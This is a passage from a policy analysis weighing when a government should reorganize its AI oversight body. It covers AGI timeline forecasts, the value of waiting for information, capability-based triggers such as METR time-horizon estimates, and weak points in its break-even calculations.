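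In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found three groups of forecasts. Some forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years, or by early 2030. In that case, the reorganization would be worthwhile only if AGI came near the end of that range and the danger rose quickly. Prediction markets and forecasts based on computing power pointed to the 2030s, which would usually leave enough time. A large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047, which would leave plenty of time. Superintelligence would arrive before the transition was over, according to Cotra's extrapolation.

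These forecasts are too unsteady to plan around. The researchers answered the survey in 2023, before the first reasoning models. Their median forecast was 13 years earlier than in a survey taken a year before, so during a transition, expert forecasts can shift by far more years than the transition takes. The forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. The 2047 date is for machines that outperform people at every task, but the date in the same survey for the full automation of labour was 2116.

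An oversight body might still be useful after AGI, so the true horizon could be longer. But if AI changes that much, a structure designed for today's models may need replacing, which would make the horizon shorter.

### The value of waiting for information

A government might also wait to learn more. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argued that a company should sometimes put off an investment it cannot undo, even if it expects a profit. If it waits, it may find out that the investment would be a mistake, so it should count the loss of that opportunity as part of the cost of investing now. A reorganization is similar, because the government cannot get the lost months back and would probably cause another dip if it changed its mind.

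Suppose the horizon is five years, the danger is constant, and officials think the new arrangement is equally likely to improve the body's work by 40 percent or not at all. The average improvement is 20 percent, as in the basic case. If they reorganize now, they can expect to gain 0.2 × 42 − 7.2, or 1.2 months of normal work. If they wait a year and learn whether the improvement is real, they will reorganize only if it is, and would then gain 0.4 × 30 − 7.2, or 4.8 months. The chance of this is one half, so the expected gain from waiting is 2.4 months, twice the gain from reorganizing now.

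If the danger doubles every year, reorganizing now becomes the better choice. It is worth about 88 months of work at today's level of danger, compared with about 79 for waiting. The information gained by waiting is still valuable, but not enough to make up for the year's delay.

The argument for waiting assumes that the government learns something in the meantime. It would learn more from a small trial in which the old and new arrangements run side by side, because leaving the old one alone for a year will not show whether the new one works.

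It is harder to learn when a jump is coming. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to decide in advance which observable events should make them reconsider their plans. Their examples include AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes rules that tighten controls automatically when certain capabilities or incidents appear, with a review every three or six months. A government about to reorganize could use such a trigger to postpone the most disruptive steps.

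It may be unclear whether a trigger has been met. Early in 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If a government had set a trigger at 40 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model had reached it. The share of AI research that AI does is even harder for outsiders to observe, and the redactions in METR's report suggest that companies will not readily publish the evidence.

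### Weak points in the calculation

Even people who follow AI closely find it hard to predict its progress a few months ahead. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March that already looked much too low. People can also expect too much. In 2025, ryan_greenblatt saw good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have brought an eight-hour horizon by August. Progress did speed up, by perhaps 50 percent, but without any very large jumps.

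Forecasting a capability jump is harder still, because the forecast also depends on how well prepared the oversight body is. An official probably cannot tell a 25 percent chance of a jump in the next 18 months from a 40 percent chance, yet in the basic case reorganizing is the better choice at 25 percent but not at 40 percent. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) does not assign such probabilities. Xavier notes that the OECD's scenarios for AI up to 2030 range from a plateau to accelerating progress, and that the OECD thinks current evidence cannot rule any of them out.

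The calculation also assumes that harm adds up evenly, so that one month with no testing is as bad as two months at half strength. In practice, losing a few key people may stop some tests, and a developer might choose to release a risky model while testing is weak. Suppose each month of lost work during the transition did twice as much harm as the calculation assumes. The basic case would then need 90 months to break even under constant danger, and the limit on the chance of a jump would fall from one third to one fifth.

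Finally, g may be negative, as it was in some respects at the merged English hospitals. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that a new arrangement turns out 10 percent worse than the old one instead of 20 percent better. The expected improvement is then 10 percent, and the break-even point under constant danger moves from 54 months to 90. If the chance is two in three, the expected improvement is zero and the reorganization never breaks even. Rising danger does not help, because it makes the losses during the transition more harmful without adding any expected gain afterwards.
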